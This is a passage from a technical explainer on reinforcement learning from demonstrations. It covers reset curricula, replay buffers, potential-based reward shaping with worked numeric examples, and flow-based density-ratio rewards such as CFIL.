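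C = max over s of d*(s)/μ(s)

Xiao (2022) notes in *On the Convergence Rates of Policy Gradient Methods* that C is finite only if practice sometimes starts in every state that the best policy visits. If we ignore discounting, the best policy spends a twentieth of its time at each step of the corridor.

| Where practice starts | C |
|---|---|
| Always at the first step | Infinite |
| Always in the last three steps | Infinite |
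| Equally often at all 20 steps | 1 |
| Half the time at the first step, otherwise at any of the 20 steps | About 2 |
| 99% of the time at the first step, otherwise at any of the 20 steps | About 100 |

Agarwal and colleagues proved that, for a simple form of policy gradient, the number of updates needed to get close to the best policy is at most proportional to C². This bound is 10,000 times larger for the last row of the table than for starting equally often everywhere. They also showed that methods using only the ordinary gradient can't avoid some dependence on C, even with the exact gradient. Their example is the long chain whose gradient is almost zero at the start.

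Another method, the natural policy gradient, rescales each update to compensate for how rarely the learner visits a state. With exact gradients, it gets within ε of the best return in at most 2/((1 − γ)²ε) updates, whatever C is. But an exact update requires the value of every action in every state, including states the learner never reaches. When the learner has to estimate these values, Agarwal and colleagues' bound on the final error again includes C, which multiplies the approximation error.

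*Rocket Landing Control with Random Annealing Jump Start Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out that a guide policy also produces a distribution of starting points. Uchendu and colleagues' guarantee assumes that a ratio like C stays below a fixed limit at every time step. The guide may choose bad actions as long as it visits the right states. Under this assumption, the learner's shortfall is at most proportional to that limit, and it shrinks with the square root of the amount of practice.

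For imitation, the demonstrator's states are an obvious choice for μ. If the demonstrator is excellent, C is close to 1. If the demonstrator never visits some states that the best policy visits, C is infinite, and the theory supports expecting at most a learner that matches the demonstrator.

### From exponential to polynomial

In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without Reinforcement Learning*, Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2023) studied methods that, like GAIL, train a reward against the learner. They proved that without resets to the demonstrator's states, some tasks with A actions and T steps require on the order of Aᵀ interactions for these methods to get at least halfway to the demonstrator's performance.

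With resets, each round of training needs at most about

T³A²/ε²

interactions to bring the training error down to ε, ignoring constants and a logarithmic factor. This holds for two methods that resemble the practical ones above. One learns the last step first and works backward, with a separate policy for each step. The other trains a single policy from randomly chosen moments in the demonstrations.

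The formula is of little use for short tasks. For a corridor of 20 steps and ε = 0.1, it gives 3.2 million interactions, more than the million that random search needs. For 100 steps, it gives 400 million, while random search would need about 10³⁰.

The proof assumes that the program can restart the learner in any demonstrated state and is given how often the demonstrator visits each state at each time step. It also assumes that the learner can represent the demonstrator's policy and that the true reward is among those the program searches. In the worst case, a learner that trains only from the demonstrator's states may fall short of the demonstrator by up to εT², because its errors can compound as they do in behaviour cloning.

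Resets are still better than cloning in many cases because the learner sees the results of its actions. Swamy and colleagues give the example of a world with three rows, where the demonstrator always stays in the middle row and only the bottom row is bad. Suppose the learner's second move sometimes mistakenly takes it down a row. A clone copies the demonstrator's first move and stays in the middle, so the mistake puts it in the bottom row. A learner that practises learns to move up first, so the same mistake does no harm.

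### Starting from part of a solution

It is easy to start a language model partway through a solution. A program can put the first part of a correct solution in the model's context and ask the model to finish it, then show less of the solution as the model improves. The reward should normally affect only the tokens the model wrote, because the model did not choose the others.

Starting the learner partway through a demonstration can also help with a text-overlap reward. Suppose a model writes only in English and scores zero against a French reference answer. If it sees the first half of that answer, it will probably continue in French, and some continuations will then share more words with the reference than others.

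*Well Begun, Half Done* (2025) found that models reasoned considerably better when they continued from the opening tokens of correct answers, and much worse when they continued from the openings of incorrect ones. Unlike a reverse curriculum, the paper's method trains the model to write better openings. It scores each opening by the results of several continuations and gradually lengthens the part it trains.

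A model can also start partway through its own answers. *Re²* (2026) cuts these at a random point in the first 80 per cent and samples several continuations from each, to teach the model when to abandon a line of reasoning and start again. Since the model could already write these openings itself, they are less likely than parts of a reference solution to help with a problem it never solves.

*Depth Before Breadth* (Du, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested a full reverse curriculum on language-model agents. The agents carried out household tasks in a text-based world, ALFWorld, or bought products that matched a description in a simulated shop, WebShop. They were rewarded only for completing the task. Each training task had a record of a successful attempt. The agent first started near the end of this record, and the starting point moved earlier whenever the agent's success rate passed a threshold.

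A late success doesn't show which of the agent's earlier actions helped, so Du and colleagues divided each attempt into two parts. The agent starts from the same point eight times and takes a few actions each time. It then tries two continuations from each distinct point it reached. The early actions get credit if they lead to a point from which the agent succeeds more often than average, and a continuation gets credit if it does better than the other one from the same point. If both continuations from one point succeed and both from another fail, comparing the continuations within each pair gives no signal, but the early actions still receive one.

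With a model of 1.5 billion parameters, the method completed 90 per cent of the household tasks and 80 per cent of the shopping tasks, compared with published results of 73 and 57 per cent for GRPO. On cleaning tasks, the small model scored 84 per cent, while the best competing method scored 95 per cent.

The reverse curriculum alone raised the success rate on the shopping tasks to 69 per cent, but it also made the agent's behaviour much narrower. By the end of this stage, eight attempts from the same point led to an average of 2.2 different places, down from 4.1 at first, and in 46 per cent of groups of eight, every attempt led to the same place. Du and colleagues therefore added a second stage in which the agent always starts at the beginning and explores for longer and longer before the program samples the continuations. This raised the success rate to 75 per cent, and the separate credit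 for early and late actions raised it to 80.

The method fails when every continuation fails, because both kinds of credit are zero. Starting near the end makes this less likely, but progress can still stop if the agent's few exploratory actions never reach a point from which it can finish the task.

### Putting demonstrations in the replay buffer

The learner can also use the demonstrator's states without starting in them. Many algorithms learn from a replay buffer, a store of past transitions, each consisting of a state, an action, a reward and the next state. These algorithms are called off-policy because the transitions don't have to come from the current learner. The program can therefore add the demonstrator's to the buffer.

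This helps because of how such algorithms estimate values. In Q-learning, a standard off-policy method, the value of an action moves towards

r + γ · (value of the best action in the next state)

In the corridor, the demonstrated transition through the last door has a reward of 1, so its value moves towards 1. At γ = 0.99, the value of the transition before it then moves towards 0.99, and after enough updates the right door at the first step has a value of about 0.83, even though the learner has not yet succeeded. A policy gradient can't learn from the demonstrations in this way because it averages over the learner's own attempts.

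The best-known imitation method of this kind is SQIL (soft Q imitation learning), which Reddy and colleagues introduced in 2019. It gives a reward of 1 to every demonstrated transition and 0 to every learner transition, and draws half of each training batch from each. If p is the demonstrator's density at a state-action pair and q is the learner's, the average reward there is p/(p + q). This is the output D of an ideal discriminator, so SQIL in effect uses D as its reward without training a discriminator.

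For a learner that starts far from the demonstrations, this reward is zero almost everywhere it goes, but the values of the states it visits can still increase towards the demonstrations. Suppose the demonstrator walks indefinitely and earns a reward of 1 per step. At γ = 0.99, a demonstrated state is worth up to 100. If the learner once took an action that led to such a state, that action is worth about 99 even though its own reward was 0. A state ten steps away is worth about 90.

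Learned values can guide the robot toward the demonstrations only from states that recorded transitions connect to them. If the robot has fallen and no attempt has got it back on its feet, no recorded transitions link the floor to the walking states, so all actions on the floor look equally worthless. A neural network might guess values for unconnected states, but those guesses could favor any action.

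*Accelerating Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Expert Bootstrapping* (2024) adds demonstrated transitions to the buffer in methods that learn a reward. The learner can then find out which of the demonstrator's states are valuable without reaching them by exploration. The paper also changes the update in those states to use the demonstrator's next action instead of the learner's, because the learner's next action is often bad early in training, which makes a good state look worse than it is. The two changes considerably reduced the time needed to match the demonstrator on standard simulated robots.

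A few demonstrations in the buffer may not be enough. In Uchendu and colleagues' grasping experiment, both the guided and unguided versions of the algorithm had the demonstrations in their buffers. With 20 demonstrations, the unguided version never learned to lift anything, while the guided version reached 91 per cent. With 200, both reached 92 per cent.

The learner may also overestimate actions it has never tried. *The Virtues of Pessimism in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes a tree of paths in which the reward is high on the demonstrator's path and low on all the others. An ordinary learner still has to try every path to discover this. The paper recommends pessimistic value estimates, which discourage the learner from leaving the demonstrator's states. It presents them as an alternative to resets when a robot can't easily be put into a chosen state.

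### Joining late skills to early ones

A learner that can finish a task from halfway may still fail from the beginning. Its first actions may take it to states slightly different from the recorded ones, where its later skills don't work. Tests from late starts don't detect this, so the learner also needs regular tests from the normal starting point.

Swamy and colleagues started some attempts in demonstrated states and the rest from the normal start. With 25 demonstrations per task, this method learned considerably faster than an improved version of GAIL in four of five environments. For simulated walking robots, starting half the attempts in demonstrated states worked better than starting all of them there, probably because a robot has to learn to speed up from rest before it can copy a steady walk. In mazes, where finding the way was the main difficulty, starting every attempt in a demonstrated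 state worked better. Training the discriminator on complete attempts from the normal start also worked better than training it on the partial attempts that began in demonstrated states.

The schedule has to move slowly enough for the learner to connect new skills to those it already has. Resnick and colleagues typically saw the success rate drop each time the window moved back and then recover. Moving the window too soon did harm, while leaving it in place too long only lost time. In Pommerman, they made successive windows overlap so that some attempts still began from starting points the learner had already practiced. Florensa and colleagues similarly kept old starting points so that the learner wouldn't forget what it had mastered.

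Chiu, Lee and colleagues (2021) observe in *Parallelized Reverse Curriculum Generation* that automatically generated starting points may be biased towards certain states, which makes the learner overfit to those states or slows the expansion of the set of starting points. They train several policies at once, each with its own critic, and regularly swap the critics between policies, which improved both the speed and the results.

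All methods that restart the learner in a chosen state require restoring that state completely. For a mathematics problem, this only requires copying text. An agent that has sent an email or bought something on a live website can't undo it by editing its context, so it needs a simulated copy of the site. On a physical robot, a guide policy or a replay buffer is usually more practical, though a guide must be good enough to reach useful states and a buffer needs enough demonstrations to connect with what the learner does.

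## Shaping: adding a reward for getting closer

Another remedy is shaping, which adds a second reward for steps that bring the learner closer to the demonstrations or the goal. But the added reward can change which behaviour is best.

In 1998, Randløv and Alstrøm rewarded a simulated bicycle for driving towards a goal but didn't penalise it for driving away. It drove in circles around its starting point. Klassen (2016) gives a version with numbers in the lecture slides *Policy invariance under reward transformations*. Every move gives a reward of −1, reaching the goal gives 100, and every move in the right direction gives an extra 3. Moving forwards gives 2 and moving back gives −1, so the bicycle gains 1 each time it does both, and it can repeat this forever.

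### Rewarding changes in potential

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999) solved this problem in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*. Their method gives every state s a number Φ(s), its potential, which should be higher in more promising states. A step from s to s′ then earns an additional

F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Shaping rewards the learner for moving to a state with higher potential and penalizes it for moving back. If γ is 1 and the potential rises by 3 with each state, the bicycle earns 2 for moving forwards and −4 for moving back. The total is −2, the same as without shaping.

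The proof adds up the shaping rewards over a whole attempt that visits states s₀, s₁, …, s_N:

(γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)) + γ(γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)) + … = γᴺΦ(s_N) − Φ(s₀)

Every potential in between appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so it cancels. The policy doesn't affect where an attempt starts, so it doesn't affect Φ(s₀). If the potential is zero where the attempt ends, shaping changes the return of every attempt from the same start by the same amount, so the best policy stays the best. Ng and colleagues also proved that no other kind of shaping reward guarantees this in every environment.

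Grześ (2017) showed in *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning* that shaping can make the learner prefer a worse ending if the final potential isn't zero. In the paper's example, one ending earns 0 and has a potential of 1,000, while another earns 100 and has a potential of 10. With γ at 0.99 and a potential of zero before the last step, the shaped rewards are 990 and 109.9, so the learner chooses the ending that earns 0. The potential must also be zero when a time limit cuts an attempt short.

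### A row of five states

Suppose a learner starts in state 1 of a row of five and can move left, move right or stay. It earns a reward of 1 for reaching state 5, which ends the attempt, and nothing before that. Let the discount factor γ be 0.9 and the potentials of states 1 to 5 be 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 0.

| Move | Original reward | Shaped reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 2 | 0 | 0.225 |
| 2 to 3 | 0 | 0.2 |
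| 3 to 4 | 0 | 0.175 |
| 4 to 5 | 1 | 0.25 |
| 4 back to 3 | 0 | −0.3 |
| Stay in 4 | 0 | −0.075 |

The shaped reward favours the right direction at every step, including those before the last move, where the original reward gives no guidance. Both rewards give a return of 0.729 for the direct route and 0.590 if the learner goes back once from state 2 to state 1.

### What shaping does for different algorithms

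The cancellation that preserves the best policy also limits how much shaping can help. If a time limit ends an attempt just as the learner reaches state 4, the final potential is zero, so the last move earns −0.5 and the discounted total is 0.225 + 0.18 − 0.405 = 0. An attempt that never left state 1 also totals 0, so a method that scores each attempt only by its return rates the two attempts equally.

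Scoring each action separately doesn't help either, if the scores are exact. Klassen notes that shaping lowers the value of a state, and of every action in it, by Φ(s), whatever the policy. Each action's advantage therefore stays the same. The exact policy gradient doesn't change either, so shaping can't restore one that had vanished.

Shaping helps algorithms whose value estimates are still wrong. Wiewiora (2003) proved in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* that a shaped learner makes the same updates as an unshaped one that starts with Φ added to its action values. The potential acts as a first guess about which states are good and directs exploration until experience replaces it. A policy gradient can benefit similarly if it credits each action mainly with the next few rewards and its critic is still inaccurate. But the guidance fades if the learner doesn't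 reach any real reward while the guess lasts.

Shaping works through early estimates, so their starting values matter. *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (Müller and Kudenko, 2025) used the true value of each state as the potential in a 25-by-25 grid, which should be the best possible guidance. Q-learning converged quickly when its action values started at 0, but not within 100,000 steps when they started at 1 or −1. Starting too high makes every untried action look better than the ones already tried, and starting too low makes the learner stick with whatever it tried first. Adding a suitable constant to the potential of every non-final state corrects the mismatch, but it can also bias the learner toward or against ending the attempt.

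### Similarity to the nearest demonstration

Ng and colleagues' theorem allows any potential, so the demonstrations can supply it. Brys, Harutyunyan and colleagues (2015), in *Reinforcement Learning from Demonstration through Shaping*, look up the most similar demonstrated state in which the demonstrator took the same action. If d is the distance to that state, measured in widths of a Gaussian (bell-shaped) curve, the potential is

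Φ(s, a) = exp(−d²/2)

It is 1 at a demonstrated pair and falls towards 0 further away. The learner still trains on the task's own reward.

In Cart Pole, where the learner moves a cart to balance a pole, shaping with a single 128-step demonstration made learning much faster. A classifier trained to copy the demonstrator needed demonstrations orders of magnitude longer to balance the pole equally well. With the longest demonstrations, though, shaping did worse than copying. The demonstrator made 5 per cent of its moves at random, and the potential gave credit for these mistakes, whereas the classifier smoothed them out.

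The researchers also tried four demonstrators in a version of Super Mario Bros. The demonstrators' average scores ranged from 962 points for a weak program to 2,619 for a near-optimal one, with a human player at 1,924. Shaping from a single game matched or beat the other methods with every demonstrator.

### How far the potential reaches

Brys and colleagues describe their potential as mountain ranges along the demonstrations, with "flat plains" everywhere else. A learner that starts on the plains gets practically no shaping reward, so it has the same problem as before. The table shows how much each of three potentials rises when the learner moves 0.1 closer to the nearest demonstration. The first is a Gaussian of width 1, the second adds 0.000001 to that Gaussian and takes the logarithm, and the third is the negative distance.

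| Distance | Gaussian potential | Its rise | Rise of the logarithm | Rise of the negative distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.61 | 0.060 | 0.095 | 0.1 |
| 3 | 0.011 | 0.0038 | 0.29 | 0.1 |
| 10 | 2 × 10⁻²² | 3 × 10⁻²² | 3 × 10⁻¹⁶ | 0.1 |

At a distance of 10, only the negative distance is a useful potential. The small constant keeps the logarithm from falling to minus infinity, but it also makes the logarithm flat beyond a distance of about 5. A potential based on a narrow Gaussian is therefore flat far from the demonstrations, as the original reward is.

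Brys and colleagues probably avoided this because their Gaussian was wide. They rescaled every state variable to run from 0 to 1, and in Cart Pole they used a variance of 0.2. A state that differs from a demonstrated one by half the range of one variable still has a potential of 0.54 if the action matches. A wider Gaussian gives a signal further from the demonstrations but distinguishes less sharply between nearby states, so its width needs tuning for each task.

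Müller and Kudenko describe a smaller complication of giving the shaping reward a long reach. If the potential is the negative distance and γ is 0.99, a learner at distance 10 earns a positive shaping reward even for moving away by less than about 0.1, because discounting shrinks the next potential. With positive potentials, very small improvements earn a negative reward. Moving closer still earns more than moving away, but a learner with badly chosen starting values may reinforce the wrong action at first.

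### Generative models

Comparing each state with stored demonstrations works poorly when states have many variables. Wu, Mozifian and Shkurti (2020), in *Shaping Rewards for Reinforcement Learning with Imperfect Demonstrations using Generative Models*, instead train a model on the demonstrated state-action pairs before practice starts. One version uses the logarithm of a learned density plus a small constant, and the other uses the output of a GAN's discriminator.

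When the potential depends on the action, the learner has to choose the action with the highest Q(s, a) + Φ(s, a), where Q is the value it has learned from shaped rewards. If it maximises Q alone, it may learn a policy that isn't the best one for the original task.

In simulation, a robot arm had to insert a peg into a hole or move an object to a target. The only reward was for success, and reinforcement learning without shaping never found that reward. Behaviour cloning succeeded only from some starting positions. Reinforcement learning with either kind of shaping reached the best policy, although the discriminator version failed in one of five runs.

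The researchers then gave the robot misleading demonstrations that lifted the peg too high and pushed it off the best path. Shaping still led to the best policy. Adding a cloning loss to reinforcement learning worked only when the loss had the right weight, and GAIL failed with both good and bad demonstrations. On a real arm, shaping produced a good policy in about 200 episodes. Wu and colleagues warn that the learner can get stuck if the model is too sharply peaked around the demonstrations, so they penalise steep changes in the density.

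In *Learning from demonstration for shaping through inverse reinforcement learning* (2016), Suay, Brys and colleagues use inverse reinforcement learning to recover a reward from the demonstrations, then derive the potential from that reward. Their earlier comparison, *Reward Shaping by Demonstration* (2015), found that this kind of potential can be more robust to bad demonstrations than a Gaussian one, while the Gaussian makes good use of local information.

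### Distance to a goal or to the next demonstrated state

*State Representation Learning for Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (2022) trains a model to estimate the smallest number of actions between two states. It uses the negative of that number as the potential for a given goal, which can be a demonstrated state. If the estimate is accurate, the potential rises toward the goal from any state that can reach it, and it accounts for walls, which straight-line distance ignores. But the estimate may be poor in regions where the model has little data.

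When the potential is based on straight-line distance, a learner may have to lower it to get around an obstacle. *Mapping Instructions and Visual Observations to Actions with Reinforcement Learning* (2017) handles this by adding a second potential that encourages the demonstrator's action when the learner is close to a demonstrated state.

*D-Shape* (Wang, Warnell and Stone, 2022) uses the negative distance to the demonstrator's state at the next time step for shaping. The learner receives this state as its current target. The method also reuses past attempts by treating the states the learner actually reached as its targets, so the learner can use failed attempts to learn how to reach those states.

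The tests of D-Shape used grids with sides of 10, 20 and 30 squares, where the learner had to cross from one corner to the opposite one. With one good demonstration, D-Shape learned faster than ordinary Q-learning and a version of Brys and colleagues' method. It also reached the best return when the demonstration went to the wrong square, up to 12 steps from the goal on the largest grid. Removing parts of the method showed that much of the improvement came from shaping and the rest from reusing past attempts.

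### Progress along a demonstration

In most demonstrations, later moments are closer to success, so a model can learn to measure progress from the order of video frames, without recorded actions. *TimeRewarder* (Liu, Wen and colleagues, 2025) trains a model to predict how far apart two frames from a demonstration are, as a share of the whole video, from −1 to 1. The distance is negative when the second frame comes from earlier in the video. During practice, the reward for each step is the model's prediction for the frames before and after it.

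The reversed pairs give the model examples of moving backwards even though every video shows a success. Without them, performance fell sharply on two tasks where the robot often failed to grasp an object, because the model treated failed grasps as partial progress.

The researchers tested the method on ten simulated robot-arm tasks, with 100 videos for each and 200,000 steps of practice. It learned faster and succeeded more often than any competing learned reward on nine of them, and on nine it also beat the simulator's hand-written reward. These runs included a separate reward for success, ten times as large as the biggest progress reward in the first 100 attempts, so they don't show that progress rewards alone are enough. The method has trouble with tasks that go back and forth. If a robot's hand passes the same point four steps before the end and again one step before it, a model given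 one frame at a time predicts the average, 2.5 steps left, in both cases.

Progress rewards often take the form Φ(s′) − Φ(s), without the discount. *Robo-Dopamine* (2025) shows that omitting the discount breaks the guarantee when the learner maximises a discounted return. The potentials no longer cancel, and the remaining terms reward the learner for spending time in states with high potential. In the row of five states, staying in state 4 would give a shaping reward of 0 per step instead of −0.075.

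Two methods address rewards that are wrong when the robot leaves the demonstrated path. *Stage-Transition Dense Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) divides expert videos into stages, rewards progress within and between them, and adds a detector for unfamiliar observations to keep the robot from exploiting the reward. If the detector simply withheld the reward, the reward would again be flat for a learner that starts far away. *Dream2Reward* (2026) predicts how the scene should change in a successful attempt and compares this with the actual change, so it can penalise a wrong move even if the resulting image looks like progress.

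### Plain bonuses and task rewards

A simpler alternative is to add wΦ(s′) to the reward at every step, where w is a weight. As *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards* explains, this rewards the potential itself, whereas potential-based shaping rewards improvement in it. A learner can therefore collect the bonus without finishing the task. In the row of five states, staying in state 4 forever earns 0.75w per step, or 7.5w in total after discounting, while finishing at once earns 1, so staying is better when w is above about 0.13.

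A plain bonus can also keep the learner from doing better than the demonstrator. If the demonstrator takes a detour, the bonus rewards the detour even after the learner has found a shortcut. Wang, Warnell and Stone compared D-Shape with a plain bonus based on the same distance. With a well-chosen weight, the bonus led to the best return even from poor demonstrations, and with a good demonstration it was the closest competitor to D-Shape. But with a weight of 25 and a poor demonstration, the learner moved away from the best return. Learning was slower with the version of Brys and colleagues' method, which used potential-based shaping, than with the plain bonus, so a safe form of shaping doesn't make up for a less useful potential.

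Potential-based shaping preserves the optimal policies of another reward, so it has to be added to one. If the original reward is zero everywhere, every policy has the same shaped return from a given start, and the learner has no incentive to imitate. When demonstrations are the only source of reward, the learner needs a demonstration reward as its objective. A potential that still varies farther from the demonstrations can then guide it towards the region where that reward varies.

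If a program can check whether the task succeeded, and the learner already succeeds occasionally, adding a task reward to the demonstration reward is simpler than designing a potential. The task reward must be larger than anything the learner could earn by delaying, so in the row of five states it must exceed 7.5w. It also makes sense to reduce the demonstration reward as the learner improves, so that the learner can surpass the demonstrator. But if the learner never succeeds, the task reward is also flat, and the learner still needs a warm start, a curriculum or a potential that reaches its starting point.

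## Estimating the two densities together

Shaping adds a second reward when the first is too flat. Another approach is to use the log density ratio log(p/q) as the reward, where p is the demonstrator's density and q is the learner's. In theory, this reward isn't flat. In the example of the two bell curves, it kept a slope of −10 at a distance where GAIL's reward was practically zero. But that calculation used the exact densities, whereas a real learner has only estimates, which can be badly wrong in the region where it starts.

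### From a divergence to a reward

Reinforcement learning with this reward minimises the reverse KL divergence, because the expected reward is the negative of that divergence:

−KL(q‖p) = Σ q (log p − log q)

Because the reward itself depends on q, the full gradient has two parts:

Σ ∇q (log p − log q) − Σ q ∇log q

A learner that treats the reward as fixed follows the first part. The second part equals −Σ ∇q, which is zero because probabilities sum to 1. An ordinary reinforcement-learning algorithm can therefore treat the reward as fixed during each update, as long as the program keeps re-estimating q.

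The term log p rewards going where the demonstrator often goes, and −log q rewards going where the learner rarely goes. Suppose a demonstrator passes an obstacle on the left 60 per cent of the time and on the right 40 per cent of the time. With log p alone, the learner does best by always going left. With both terms, the two sides earn the same reward only when the learner also splits its choices 60 to 40.

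### Normalizing flows

A density model has to give a number for any state-action pair, and its total over the whole space must be 1. A normalizing flow does this by taking a simple distribution, usually a standard normal one, and reshaping it with an invertible function. If the function g turns a data point x into a point z = g(x) of the simple distribution, the change-of-variables formula gives the density of x:

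log p(x) = log p_z(g(x)) + log |det ∂g/∂x|

The determinant measures how much g stretches or shrinks the space around x. For example, let g(x) = (x − 3)/2. At x = 3, z is 0, where the standard normal density is about 0.40. Because g halves the width of every interval, the same probability is spread over twice the width in the data, so the density at x = 3 is half of 0.40, or about 0.20. This flow gives a normal distribution with mean 3 and standard deviation 2.

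Practical flows use neural networks to set the stretching and shifting, and train by maximum likelihood, which means raising log p(x) on the training data. One common design, the masked autoregressive flow, treats the variables in order:

zᵢ = xᵢ · exp(sᵢ) + tᵢ

The network calculates sᵢ and tᵢ from the variables before xᵢ. The logarithm of the determinant is then the sum of the sᵢ, which takes little computation.

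Chen, Ganguly and colleagues (2024), in *Deep Generative Models for Offline Policy Learning*, divide imitation methods that use flows into those that use them to measure densities and those that use them as policies. *Normalizing Flows are Capable Models for Continuous Control* (2025) is a successful example of using flows as policies, but only the density methods provide a reward.

### Why two separately trained models fail

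Training one flow on the demonstrations and another on the learner's behaviour, then subtracting their log-densities, can give a poor estimate of log p − log q. The learner collects its rewards at its own state-action pairs, where the demonstrator's flow has no training data. As the learner approaches the demonstrations, its own flow has the same problem.

Maximum likelihood does little to control a density away from the training data. In the bell-curve example, the demonstrator's true log density at x = 10 is about −51. Suppose the fitted model wrongly spreads 0.1 per cent of its probability evenly between 9 and 11. Its average log-likelihood on the demonstrations falls by only 0.001, too little to notice with a limited number of recordings. But its log density at x = 10 is −7.6, so the reward there is about −7 instead of −50. The reward is also the same at 9 as at 11, so the learner can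 no longer use it to work out which way to move.

Real flows make errors of this kind. In *Why Normalizing Flows Fail to Detect Out-of-Distribution Data*, Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2020) describe a flow trained on pictures of clothing that gave higher likelihoods to handwritten digits than to clothing. They explain that any imperfect model puts some probability outside its training data, and that where it puts that probability doesn't change the likelihood of the training data. The network's design determines where it goes. In image flows, much of the likelihood comes from predicting each pixel from its neighbours, which works about as well on digits as on clothes.

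### The Donsker-Varadhan formula

Coupled Flow Imitation Learning (CFIL), the method that Freund and colleagues proposed in 2023, trains the two flows together. It uses a formula by Donsker and Varadhan that turns the KL divergence into a maximisation problem:

KL(q‖p) = max over f of [ E_q(f) − log E_p(exp f) ]

Here f is any function that gives a number to each state-action pair, E_q is an average over the learner's pairs, and E_p is an average over the demonstrator's. To see why the formula holds, let Z = E_p(exp f). Then h = p · exp(f)/Z is itself a probability distribution, and the expression in brackets equals KL(q‖p) − KL(q‖h). It is largest when h equals q, which happens when

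f = log(q/p) + C

for any constant C. The negative of the best f is therefore the reward we want, apart from the constant, which matters only in tasks that can end early.

CFIL writes f as the difference between two flows, log q̂ − log p̂, where q̂ models the learner and p̂ the demonstrator. Maximising the expression raises f on the learner's pairs and lowers it on the demonstrator's. Raising f on the learner's pairs pushes q̂ up and p̂ down there, so the demonstrator's flow is now trained on the pairs where the reward depends on it. There is some reason to expect this to work, because Kirichenko and colleagues found that flows can give high likelihoods to one dataset and low likelihoods to another if they are trained explicitly to tell the two apart.

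Joint training determines how high f should be on the learner's pairs, but it does little to determine the slope of f there when the two distributions barely overlap. A perfect discriminator has the same problem. The shape of the flows may help. A single autoregressive layer with a normal starting distribution makes each variable normally distributed given the ones before it. In one dimension, the log ratio of two such flows is therefore a straight line or a parabola, which can't level off over a whole region as an ordinary network can.

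### The method step by step

1. The learner practises with soft actor-critic, a standard off-policy algorithm, and earns −f at each step.
2. After every 1,000 steps, the program draws ten batches of 100 pairs from the demonstrations and ten from the learner's stored experience.
3. It smooths the pairs by changing every number in them at random by up to 25 per cent of its value. A joint angle of 0.4 becomes a random value between 0.3 and 0.5.
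4. It adjusts both flows to increase the Donsker-Varadhan expression on the smoothed pairs. An additional loss also trains each flow on its own data by maximum likelihood.

In both the training and the reward, the program uses a squashed version of f:

f = 6 tanh( (log q̂ − log p̂)/15 )

The function tanh is close to a straight line near zero and levels off at −1 and 1, so f always stays between −6 and 6. Without this limit, if the learner and the demonstrator never overlap, a function equal to M on the learner's pairs and −M on the demonstrator's gives the Donsker-Varadhan expression a value of 2M, and training can raise M indefinitely. With the limit, the expression can't exceed 12.

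Another weakness of the formula is that the logarithm of an average over 100 samples is a biased estimate of the logarithm of the true average. In *Markov Balance Satisfaction Improves Performance in Strictly Batch Offline Imitation Learning*, Agrawal, Dahlin and colleagues (2024) criticise ValueDICE, an earlier method based on the same formula, for this kind of gradient bias. Freund and colleagues left the bias uncorrected because it did not hurt their results.

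### Which parts matter

Freund and colleagues tested the method on five simulated robots with a single demonstration trajectory, and then removed or replaced parts of the method. Each score in the table is an average over 25 runs, five for each robot, and the demonstrator scores 1.

| Version | Score |
|---|---|
| Full method | 1.012 |
| Ordinary neural network in place of the two flows | 0.196 |
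| Separately trained flows, with squashing | 0.158 |
| Separately trained flows, without squashing | 0.090 |
| Demonstrator's density alone as the reward | −0.051 |
| Jointly trained flows, without squashing | −0.091 |

Joint training and squashing only work together. With joint training, the learner matched the demonstrator when squashing was used and learned nothing without it. Squashing made little difference to the separate flows, probably because maximum likelihood never pushes their difference towards infinity.

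The ordinary network failed on HalfCheetah and scored only between 0.15 and 0.36 on the other robots. It was trained on the same Donsker-Varadhan expression, so its low scores suggest that the form of the flows matters too. Smoothing and the additional likelihood loss were less important. Both helped, but the method worked without them and wasn't sensitive to their exact strength.

### Results against other methods

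With one demonstration, CFIL matched or beat ValueDICE, behaviour cloning and Kostrikov and colleagues' Discriminator-Actor-Critic on all five robots, and it won by a very large margin on Ant and Humanoid. Freund and colleagues say it reached expert level on all five, although its average on Walker2d was 0.85.

Two other methods learned faster than this one on the tasks where they succeeded. ValueDICE needed far less practice, though its performance sometimes declined afterwards, and Discriminator-Actor-Critic was slightly faster.

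CFIL also worked without the demonstrator's actions. With the same settings, the learner still reached expert level when the flows modelled only pairs of successive states, or even single states. OPOLO, a method designed for learning from states alone, performed poorly when given a single trajectory.

In a harder test, the researchers kept only every 10th, 20th, 50th or 100th transition. Keeping every 100th left ten state-action pairs. CFIL generally beat Discriminator-Actor-Critic again, but it needed different settings, including a tighter squashing function, 3 tanh(x/10). CFIL did worse on HalfCheetah because some runs crashed.

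### How far the squashed reward reaches

These experiments used the benchmarks' ordinary starting positions, not deliberately distant ones, so the learner's first few states resembled the demonstrator's.

The two bell curves show how squashing would affect a learner that starts farther from the demonstrations. The figures below come from a separate calculation, not from the CFIL paper. They give the size of the reward's slope in the middle of the learner's distribution, assuming the flows have learned the true densities.

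| Gap between the means | Slope of the raw log ratio | Slope after squashing | Squashed reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 1.1 | −1.7 |
| 5 | 5 | 1.1 | −4.1 |
| 7 | 7 | 0.4 | −5.6 |
| 10 | 10 | 0.02 | −5.98 |
| 15 | 15 | 0.000007 | −6.00 |

Squashing removes little of the slope at a gap of 3 but nearly all of it at a gap of 10. The gradient at a gap of 10, averaged over all the learner's samples, is still about 0.05 because the samples nearest the demonstrator have steeper slopes. That is 200 times smaller than with the raw log ratio but about 10,000 times larger than with GAIL's reward. Squashing therefore keeps training from exploding, but it also shortens the distance over which the reward gives a useful gradient. The tighter version, 3 tanh(x/10), has a slope of 0.0005 at a gap of 10.

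Training may flatten the reward further. The Donsker-Varadhan expression contains the squashed f, and at a gap of 10 the expression is highest when f is as close as possible to 6 on almost all the learner's samples. The likelihood loss pulls the flows back towards the true densities, but it is not guaranteed to prevent this flattening.

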